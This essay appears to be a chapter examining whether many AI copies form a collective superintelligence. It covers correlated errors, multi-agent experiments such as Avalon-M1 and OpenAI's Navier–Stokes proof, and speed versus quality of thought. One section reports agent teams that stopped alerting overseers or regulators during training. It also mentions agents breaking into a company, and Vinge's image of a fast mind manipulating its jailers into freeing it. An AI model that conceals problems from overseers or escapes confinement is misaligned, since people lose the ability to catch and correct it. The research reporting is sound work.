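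AI researchers could run out of leads, because they cannot try every possible design at once. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions of the model, and storing them all would take more space than the observable universe contains. The researchers therefore have to choose which few to try, and good choices depend on what earlier experiments found.

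Coordination slows some kinds of work more than others. A million instances that each answer a different customer's question hardly need to communicate, so their total output grows almost in proportion to their number. Coordination slows work most when all the instances are working towards a single result with many interlocking parts.

### Shared errors

Adding instances can also make an answer more accurate. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, many of their errors cancel out in the average because some guess too high and others too low. But copies of one model share parameters, so when one guesses too high, the others probably will as well.

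Suppose that *N* instances each estimate some quantity, and that the errors of each have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter around zero). Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two instances, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², so

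variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*

If *M* instances had unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judgements the *N* correlated ones are worth:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.1 and a million copies, the effective number is 1,000,000 / 100,001, or about ten. As *N* grows, it approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

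| Instances | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.1, a hundred copies together are nearly as accurate as a million. The 0.1 figure is only an illustration. Real correlations vary with the model and the question, which is one reason to run experiments with teams of AI agents.

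The formula assumes that every instance is equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated and that the group takes a simple average. It applies only to pooled judgements on the same question, so it doesn't limit how much software a million copies can produce if each writes a different piece. It also doesn't cover cases where correct answers can be reliably recognised, because a group can then benefit from a single success among many failures.

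Several things would lower *r*:

- Different information helps when the errors come from gaps in the evidence. Two instances that read different documents will not both be misled by the same forged invoice.
- Different roles can help too. An instance with instructions to find the flaw in a plan may notice something that its authors passed over.
- Different training goes deepest because it changes the parameters themselves, but the developer then has to pay for more than one training run, or at least for extra training of some copies.

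Models also generate text partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question. That randomness helps cancel out occasional mistakes, but does little to correct a falsehood that all the copies learned in training.

Mixing models can substantially increase the number of independent judgements. Suppose a population consists of five equally large groups, each running a different model, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups and 0.02 between them. The average correlation across the population is then about 0.036, however many instances there are, and the effective number of independent judgements rises from ten to 28, which is still far below a million.

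Trammell thinks shared biases severely limit groups of AI copies today. He writes that these biases would matter even if every copy were as smart as Einstein, because a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. (The two physicists disagreed about it for decades.) He expects the limitation to fade because developers can alter neural networks much more freely than anyone can alter a brain, so an AI team could eventually be more diverse than a human team of the same size. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from working together, beyond getting through more work.

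### What human groups have managed

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World had about a day to vote on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had put more effort into the game than into any other in his life.

The game is evidence that a well-organised group can play far better than its typical member, but it is weaker evidence that large numbers help. Four young players advised the World, and for about forty moves in a row voters chose the move recommended by one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, who worked with other strong players to collect and check the team's analysis. Since most voters relied on the same few advisers, the 50,000 votes reflected far fewer independent judgements. The World also lost to one better player,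 despite its numbers and the time it had to think.

But unlike the World team, the standard population is made up entirely of members as good as Kasparov, so the closer comparison would be a game between Kasparov and a million copies of himself. The copies could divide the analysis of possible continuations among them, which would surely help, but they would share his blind spots.

Psychologists have tried to measure the ability of groups the way IQ tests measure the ability of individuals. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 699 people in groups of two to five a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained over 40% of the variation between groups. The factor correlated only weakly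 with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with the intelligence of its most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and shared the conversation more evenly.

Others have disputed this. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the evidence and found weak support for a single general factor. In three studies with 312 people in total, Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, found that the IQs of individual members explained about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found a general factor that depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill.

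The dispute matters here because it is about how much organisation adds when the members' ability is fixed. If Bates and Gupta are right, most of what a group of top-human-level minds can do comes from its members' ability. If Woolley and her colleagues are right, there is more to gain from improving how the members cooperate. But neither side tested groups of more than a few people, and groups that small don't have the problems of a six-level hierarchy.

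Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its output in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity growth per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years on average.

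This apparent drawback of large research populations has two possible explanations. Researchers may get in each other's way as their number grows, or the remaining problems may be harder because earlier researchers solved the easy ones. Commenters debated these explanations in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*. One blamed organisation, saying that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. A physicist replied by describing work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The experiments that won a Nobel Prize had been fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable result required a stack of several layers, precisely aligned and perfectly clean. The physicist had done one of the simple experiments but could not repeat it for a second paper.

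A million extra researchers would still be very useful if harder problems explain most of the decline, because they would work through the hard problems sooner, but many would be wasted if crowding explains it. The two explanations are hard to separate in the historical data because the number of researchers and the difficulty of the problems rose together. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, which would hold the starting difficulty constant.

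### Which human limits copies escape

Much of Brooks's argument depends on facts about people that do not apply to AI instances. A new engineer may need months to learn how a project works, but a new instance can start with a copy of everything an experienced instance has in memory, so adding it to a late project takes almost none of the others' time. Genewein and colleagues describe training one specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience, copying it as often as demand requires and halting the copies when the work is done. A company that needs ten thousand experts on a particular chip for one week would have to train only one and copy it.

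Copies can also communicate more directly. A human scientist must turn years of experience into a few pages of text, and readers recover only part of it. Instances of the same model can exchange complete records of their work, and can even pool the changes that learning makes to their parameters. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, which would make many layers of management unnecessary. But if each of a million instances sent a report of 100 tokens, the executive would have to read 100 million tokens, a hundred times what a model with a context window of a million tokens can take in at once. It could have other instances summarise the reports, but that would rebuild part of the management hierarchy.

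Human organisations also spend a lot of effort on conflicts of interest. Employees compete for promotion, hide mistakes and leave to start rival firms, which Trammell expects AI models not to do. *Superintelligence 5* lists shared goals as an advantage of copying software. Copies might still compete if, for example, each tried to complete its own task and there were too few chips for all of them.

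Trammell concludes that replacing human researchers with AI could produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. He doesn't think it would remove the limit on that number, because AI instances must still wait for earlier steps, find leads worth following and fit their results together. Copying an instance also doesn't provide another laboratory or particle collider.

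Shared errors limit what a group of minds can achieve, and copying makes this problem worse. Instances with identical parameters can most easily pool what they learn, but they also have the same blind spots. Training the copies differently makes their judgements more independent but their experience harder to merge. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in current AI teams is often superficial, as when one general model gets different instructions for each role. In such a team, a bad argument that persuades the instance writing a plan will often persuade the instance reviewing it too.

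## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI agents gain from working together. The scores are easy to misread because a team usually does far more computation than the single agent it is compared with. If one agent could get the same result by doing the same computation over a longer period, the team has only saved time. Otherwise, the team can do something its members cannot do alone, as a collective superintelligence would have to on a much larger scale. It also matters who organised the team, because researchers who divide up the work themselves contribute some of the intelligence.

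### Two million agents and no plan

MoltBook is a social media site where over two million AI agents post, comment and react to each other. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether a crowd of agents becomes more capable than its members when nobody organises it. They counted a group as collectively intelligent if it did better on a task than its best member could alone. This is a much lower standard than Bostrom's for a collective superintelligence.

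The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, which posted tasks with known answers and then stayed out of the discussion. The hardest tasks came from tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Others required agents to combine facts that several contributors had posted, and the easiest required little more than counting in turn.

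The crowd did far worse on the hard questions than leading models did alone. Most posts that called for combining facts got no reply, although the agents that did reply often combined the facts correctly. Even the counting tasks mostly went unanswered.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked engagement more than ability. Agents that never read each other's posts work separately, however many there are. But nobody had given the agents on MoltBook a shared project or a reason to help a stranger with a riddle. The result is therefore good evidence that numbers alone do not produce collective intelligence, but weak evidence about what a million instances could do if a developer put them to work on one goal.

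### A team of nine against one patient agent

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), from the company General Reasoning, is a much better test of organised teams. It describes a model with 120 billion parameters that was trained to work as a small company. A lead agent, called the CEO, reads the task and chooses up to eight specialists. All the agents share the same parameters, so a quantitative analyst differs from a data engineer only in its instructions and in what it has read so far. They communicate through a message board and shared files, and each can read the full record of a colleague's work.

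During training, every agent received the same reward, based on the team's total result, and the researchers did not try to measure individual contributions. They stopped each task after a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, so that teams would benefit from working in parallel. They also penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than the maximum allowed. The researchers supplied the tools and set the maximum team size, while the agents learned which roles to create and how to divide the work.

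On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a test of proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one agent scored 23.8% and the CEO with eight specialists scored 39.0%. To find out how much of this gain came from extra computation, the researchers ran two more comparisons. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the full team. In the other, eight agents worked on the task without communicating, and another copy of the model chose one of their answers.

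| Test | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the largest team | Eight separate agents | CEO and 2 specialists | CEO and 4 | CEO and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Finding information (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% |
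| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| Difficult coding tasks (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | 27.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |

A single agent given as many tokens as the full team scored 38.8% on the proofs, almost exactly the team's result. Across the 11 tests on which the team beat an ordinary single agent, the agent with the larger token budget achieved about four fifths of the team's combined gain. Most of the team's gain therefore came from more thinking, which a single agent could have done alone.

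The remaining fifth might be a real benefit of cooperation. The team kept a lead of four points on professional work and seven on finding information. The smaller teams also beat the patient agent on the proofs, by five or six points. But picking the best of three team sizes for each test afterwards lets luck inflate the winning score, so Zarov and colleagues use the eight-specialist team for their main results. Averaged over 14 tests, that team beat the eight separate agents by less than a point. The separate agents won clearly on finding information, where one of eight attempts often succeeds and the model choosing between them can pick it out.

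### What the team saved was time

The full team reached scores similar to the patient agent's in about a third of the time. It took 48 minutes on average to solve an Olympiad problem, while the patient agent took 132. The separate agents took nearly twice as long as the team, because the last step had to wait for the slowest of them and for a copy of the model to read all eight attempts. The researchers calculated these times by assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens per second and leaving out delays from busy servers.

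Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what more agents could do. Suppose a share *p* of the work can be spread evenly over nine agents and the rest must happen in sequence. If the team needs a third of the single agent's time, then

(1 − *p*) + *p*/9 = 1/3, so *p* = 0.75

A quarter of the work would then be serial, and even an unlimited number of agents would finish only four times as fast as one. This figure is an average, and a larger team might find a better way to divide the work. But it roughly agrees with the researchers' finding that 26% to 50% of the team's tokens, depending on the test, lay on the critical path. On this estimate, one agent that thought four times as fast could match an unlimited team, provided its tools did not slow it down.

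A team also costs more than an ordinary agent that stops when it thinks it has finished. On 11 of the 12 tests for which the researchers calculated times, the full team wrote four to eight times as many tokens as that agent. It took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long. The extra expense makes sense for someone who wants a better answer without waiting for hours.

The time a team spends getting organized matters less on longer tasks. In an experiment modelled on one in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 5.5, the researchers gave a single agent and a full team the same fixed time for research. The team did worse with three minutes, some of which it spent deciding whom to hire, but better with five, ten or twenty. On EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, the single agent led for roughly the first 24 minutes. Teams with two or four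 specialists then overtook it and finished slightly ahead, with scores of 0.192 and 0.198 against its 0.185. The team with eight specialists finished slightly behind it, at 0.181.

### Where more agents make things worse

Extra specialists did not help much with programming, and often made the results worse. The full team scored almost seven points less than a single agent on the command-line tasks and four points less on the difficult coding tasks, although a team with two specialists did well on those. On KellyBench, a test in which agents try to make money by betting, the single agent lost about 4% of its money and the full team lost 23%.

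Kim and colleagues had found a similar split earlier in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared single agents with several kinds of team, given the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can look into revenue, costs and competitors separately, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the previous one, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems.

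The Avalon results only partly fit that last rule. The largest gains came on tests where the single agent scored below 25%, such as the proofs and the professional work. But on Humanity's Last Exam, where the single agent scored 24.4%, the full team gained only three points, and on the difficult coding tasks the team did worse, even though the single agent scored only 27.5%. How far agents can divide a task seems to matter at least as much as how hard the task is.

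Cooperation is also partly a skill. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same company structure without training them for it, each scored lower as a full team than as a single agent on 12 of 16 tests. The researchers caution that the models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with teamwork. Even so, early attempts to make agents cooperate could understate what the same agents would achieve together with practice.

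The trained teams spent 12% of their time on coordination with one specialist and 30% with eight. This is close to what a hierarchy would need and much less than they would need if every agent talked to every other. Each time the number of specialists doubled, a team wrote about 33% more lines of code. The increase was 58% on open-ended tasks and 24% on tasks with a fixed specification, which leave less for the extra agents to do.

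Extending these trends from eight specialists to a million is very unreliable, but it gives a sense of what they imply. A million specialists would write about 290 times as much code as one if output grew by 33% with each doubling of their number, and about 9,000 times as much if it grew by 58%. The true rates could be higher, because the figures don't account for the CEO's own contribution, which makes small teams look more productive per specialist. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work.

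During training, the agents changed how they organised software projects. Early teams usually split a program into components and gave one to each specialist. Later teams more often had a lead engineer write the core of the program while others tested and reviewed it. Fred Brooks described much the same arrangement for human programmers, comparing it to a surgical team. The share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

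### Teams that stopped telling people

Agents can cooperate more closely without becoming more open with the people overseeing them. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in three simulated scenarios at ten points in its training, with 30 runs each time. In the first, a group of agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, engineers came under pressure to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, other agents pressed the group to join a cyberattack that would earn credit for unsolved tasks. This last scenario resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

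The agents refused almost every time. None took control from the humans or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. But in two of the scenarios they became much less likely to tell anyone outside the group:

- In the takeover scenario, an agent reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run at the first check. From the middle of training onwards, this happened in at most 7% of runs.
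- In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs in which an agent alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero.
- In the falsified-report scenario, the share of engineers who went to the regulator fell from 68% to 36%, recovered to 68%, and ended at 53%.

The researchers suspect this happened because training rewarded the team's results and never rewarded reporting to outsiders, but they did not test that explanation. It is also unclear whether teamwork was the cause, since a model trained to get results on its own might also have stopped reporting. The loss of reporting matters for the risk argument because a human overseer cannot read everything a large population of AIs writes, and may depend on some of them to report problems.

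### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

OpenAI ran a far larger team in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity ν, subject to an outside force *f*, they can take the form

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*

together with the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

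The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B hold that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. Statements C and D hold that the flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex forms that shrinks and stretches as it spins ever faster, while the total energy stays finite.

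This would be easy if the force didn't have to be smooth. One could write down almost any flow that breaks down, put it into the equation and calculate the force needed to produce it. But that force would normally become infinite too. The prover has to find a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and friction all grow without limit but cancel precisely enough that the remaining force is smooth.

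Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built flows with a singularity by combining infinitely many layers. Each layer had a smooth force, but the total force was rough. The remaining problem was to produce a singularity with a smooth total force.

According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in about 88 hours. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. The agents used a new model, still in training, that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A researcher at the company said the computing cost several million dollars.

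Human researchers steered the work throughout:

1. They chose to attempt the Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them.
2. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove smoothness and others to prove breakdown.
3. They also set easier problems. About 100 agents spent 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and proved that it can break down with no outside force.
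4. That success persuaded the researchers to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and show them the Euler proof.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.
6. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it partway through.

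The agents did the mathematics, but the researchers, much like a chief executive, chose the targets, reassigned agents and decided when groups should share ideas.

The number of messages suggests that most agents had little direct contact with each other. Ten thousand agents can form about 50 million pairs, so 2.7 million messages would be enough for only about one pair in 18 to exchange a private message. Some messages probably went to whole groups, in which case more agents would have heard from each other. On average, the agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, which is about a fifth of the tokens a person thinks in a working day, by Epoch AI's estimate.

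At the conversion rates given earlier, 130 billion tokens correspond to between 65 and 2,200 human working years. The standard population could do even the larger amount of work in less than half an hour, if it could do all the work in parallel.

### Whether the proof is right, and whose it is

After the agents finished, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a programming language for proofs, and checking it. Lean rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted to prove.

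In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, so the problem is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

Mathematicians have mostly treated the result as real. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that it had been solved. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours* explains that the institute officially recognizes a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI says it will not claim the institute's prize.

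The proof also leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force pushing it. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved that it can. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported that nobody outside their team had confirmed the proof, and that they had not released a numerical certificate it depends on.

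Buckmaster and Alpöge are also involved in a dispute over OpenAI's proof. Half a day before OpenAI announced it, they had published a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, which they found with the help of several AI models, including some of OpenAI's. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen that work, and that it had not accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It acknowledged that the pair had solved the forced Euler problem first.

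According to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution to the Euler problem used a very different method from the other team's, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar one. Both teams relied heavily on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity doesn't establish copying, but it does mean that the agents started from a promising human strategy. Their achievement was to complete it, which is easier than inventing it, though specialists had failed at the remaining step.

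### Numbers or a better model?

OpenAI's account does not include a run in which one agent worked alone with the same total computation, or one in which 10,000 agents used an older model. Without these comparisons, we cannot tell how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the better model.

Using many instances clearly saved time. A single instance writing 200 tokens per second would need about 20 years to produce 130 billion tokens, and the team took less than four days. A single instance might not have needed that many tokens, because much of the team's work was presumably duplicated or led nowhere. It could also have spent the 20 years on a bad approach. In the Avalon experiments, a single agent that worked for longer could make up most of a team's advantage, but those tasks took minutes or hours, and nobody has shown that one instance can keep a line of research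 going for the equivalent of decades.

Several facts suggest that the model's quality helps explain the success. OpenAI started the project partly because the new model had done so much better than its predecessors on internal tests, and it switched to a still better version before the work was finished. The Euler result settled a closely related, though not equally hard, open problem with only about 100 agents, a hundredth of the workforce. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also reached the forced Euler result with weaker models, although their own expertise may have reduced the need for a larger workforce like OpenAI's.

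We also can't treat the 10,000 agents as a small version of the standard population, because nobody knows whether OpenAI's model stays within the human limit in mathematics. If each agent was already better than any human at this kind of problem, the result is weak evidence of what many human-level mathematicians could do.

A fair test would give the same problem, such as finding a proof, and the same total number of tokens to one instance of a new model, to 100 and to 10,000, then repeat the series with an older model. If 10,000 copies of the older model found the proof while one copy of the new model failed, the success would be due mostly to organisation and numbers. If 100 copies of the new model succeeded where 10,000 copies of the older one failed, the difference would be due to how well each copy thinks.

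## Quality: thinking better, not only faster or in greater numbers

The cap on the standard population rules out quality superintelligence in any single instance, however fast the instances are and however many of them run. But some people think a better mind is just a faster one with more memory. If they are right, capping the quality of an AI's thinking without limiting its speed or memory would have no effect.

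### Two gaps that speed does not explain

*Superintelligence 5* describes a quality superintelligence as a system that can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no better or faster at the tasks they can do. This is more useful than Bostrom's definition, which requires a system "vastly qualitatively smarter" than a human mind but leaves "smarter" undefined.

Nobody can point to such a system, so Bostrom supports the idea with two comparisons, the first between humans and other animals. He attributes humanity's success to its ability to think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate knowledge over generations. Neither speed nor numbers seems to explain this success, since a chimpanzee's neurons are about as fast as a person's and ants outnumber people by more than a million to one. Brain size alone doesn't explain it either, since an elephant's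 brain is about three times as heavy as a human's.

The second comparison is between people with and without a particular mental faculty. For example, someone with face blindness may be highly intelligent and still fail to recognise their own sister in a photograph. Looking at it for an hour won't help much, and neither will asking ten other people with the same condition. They might work out who she is from her hair or glasses, but this is slower and less reliable than recognising her face, which most people can do at a glance. Humans in general may lack other faculties without noticing, because nobody has them.

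A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a "codic cortex", Yudkowsky's name for a part of the mind specialised in understanding computer code, which no human has. Programmers know how to prove that a program does what it should, but this takes so much work that they usually skip it and fix the bugs later. A mind with a codic cortex might see a bug as easily as a person sees a frown.

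Bostrom argues that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers can do far more than any group of apes, which suggests that people owe their achievements to better brains and not to living in a huge society. *Superintelligence 5* objects that even an isolated band inherits language and techniques from many earlier generations, so some of the gap between humans and animals may come from the number of people who have contributed over time. But chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from each other, and they have accumulated very little. A group can build up knowledge only if its members can pass on and improve complicated ideas, and that ability depends on the quality of their thinking.

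### A dog at a million times normal speed

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge separated speed from quality two decades before Bostrom's book. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was arguing that people could not safely keep a superhuman AI locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, they would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. (A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters.)

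Vinge called this fast-thinking kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, though he found it hard to say what it would be like. He illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

Presumably it would not. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would pass in about nine hours, and the dog still wouldn't know what a prime number is. A million such dogs would do no better. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, but then the improvement would come from the rewiring rather than the speed.

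The standard population, at ten times human speed, is a mild case of weak superhumanity. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind sped up a million times would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He also thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. These limits matter less for AI instances, because a developer can replace a stale copy with a fresh one.

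The thought experiment shows that speed cannot replace every kind of mental ability, but it doesn't show that a mind could be to humans as humans are to dogs. There are good reasons to think that much better minds are possible. Carlsmith points out that the brain has tight limits on its cell count, energy supply, memory and signal speed, and he thinks human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. The website organism.earth quotes a similar remark by Bostrom, that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species" able to start a technological civilisation. He reasons that humans got there first and are not especially well adapted to the role. If evolution raises intelligence gradually, the first species able to start such a civilisation will probably be only just intelligent enough to do it.

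But the step from dog to human could be a threshold that minds cross only once. No amount of teaching will get a dog to understand algebra, but people can learn ideas they would never have thought of themselves. So minds far better than ours might still be able to explain their discoveries to us.

### The argument that better minds are only faster

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters. Part of his case rests on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one at a time, according to a fixed list of rules. As far as anyone knows, it can compute anything that any computer can, if it has enough time. The argument runs as follows:

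1. Whatever a machine mind does, it does by following an explicit procedure, however long.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any explicit procedure, one step at a time, as a Turing machine would.
3. People can therefore compute, in principle, whatever a machine can.
4. The only remaining differences are in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with tools.
5. A better mind is therefore only a faster one with more memory.

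*Superintelligence 5* discusses a short form of this argument, based on a note in Bostrom's book, and asks whether quality superintelligence is really different from speed superintelligence. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that human hardware is limited only in speed and memory, and that technology could raise both to the level of any other being in the universe.

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no tool can help, then Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers an appeal to the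 supernatural. He concludes that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. He also guesses that a true AI would be a "universal explainer" of the same kind, and so not fundamentally more intelligent than a person.

### Following a procedure and finding one

Premise 2 is nearly true. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* had emulated a Turing machine in a class and thought that even a massive team would struggle, because people make too many mistakes. Another replied that the team could build in safeguards. If each person gets one step in a thousand wrong, someone working alone would make about a thousand mistakes in a million steps. If five people did every step and went with the majority answer, they would have about a 99% chance of finishing without an error, provided their mistakes were unrelated.

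Time is a much bigger problem. At the earlier estimate of 400 billion operations per token, a person who did one operation per second without sleeping would need about 12,700 years to work out a single token of GPT-5's output by hand. The whole standard population, dividing the arithmetic perfectly, would need 11 hours per token. Deutsch accepts that time matters. He mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and says that people could not solve many versions of it within the age of the universe. But in his argument "can" means possible in principle, while in the definition of a quality superintelligence it means possible in practice.

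The population could use computers instead of doing the arithmetic by hand, but it would still need to know which program to run. The argument assumes that someone has already supplied the procedure. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* imagines giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey knows it wants bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them. The commenter expects to do better than the monkey, but would still be limited to the programs they could think of.

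In theory, a person could find the right program by trying every possible one, but no physically possible computer could try even all the programs that are exactly 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of text), because there are about 10<sup>301</sup> of them. To match a mind that found the right one in an afternoon, a person searching this way would need an impossible amount of extra speed, so describing that mind as "only faster" would be misleading.

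Deutsch's view of apes also suggests that quality is separate from speed. He tells Patel that someone could probably give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, and he expects that its smaller memory would be enough. If he is right, apes lack the right program more than they lack speed or memory, which is close to Vinge's point about the rewired dog. Two minds with equally good hardware can then differ enormously because of how they think.

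Deutsch answers that the human program is already universal, so a better one could not explain anything that ours could never explain. Patel points to a literacy survey in which roughly one in five American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replies that they could learn to, and could even learn quantum computing, if they absorbed enough of the surrounding culture. Even if that's true, the learning might take decades. If an AI needs only a week for something that people could learn only over centuries, it has a large practical advantage.

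It is also possible to follow every step without understanding the result. A commenter in the discussion of Deutsch's book says that a kindergartner could learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, which computer circuits carry out. The child would have no idea what they were for, and could not work them out again after forgetting them.

Writing things down only partly makes up for a limited working memory. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimates that human working memory holds four or five chunks. A page can store far more, but a person still has to compare the items in their head. If seeing a pattern meant checking every possible order of the items, five items would need 120 checks and nine would need 362,880. An explanation with too many parts for a person to consider at once could be useless to us but obvious to a mind with a larger working memory.

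Deutsch's argument is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence would have ideas that people could not understand even in principle. It doesn't show that a realistic increase in speed, such as the standard population's factor of ten, can replace better thinking.

### A score over every possible task

Comparing speed and quality more precisely requires a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed dozens of definitions and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any situation that responds to what an agent does and rewards it for doing well, such as a maze, a market or a game of chess. Their formal measure averages an agent's performance over all the environments that a computer could simulate:

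intelligence of agent *π* = sum over all environments *μ* of 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*μ*, *π*)

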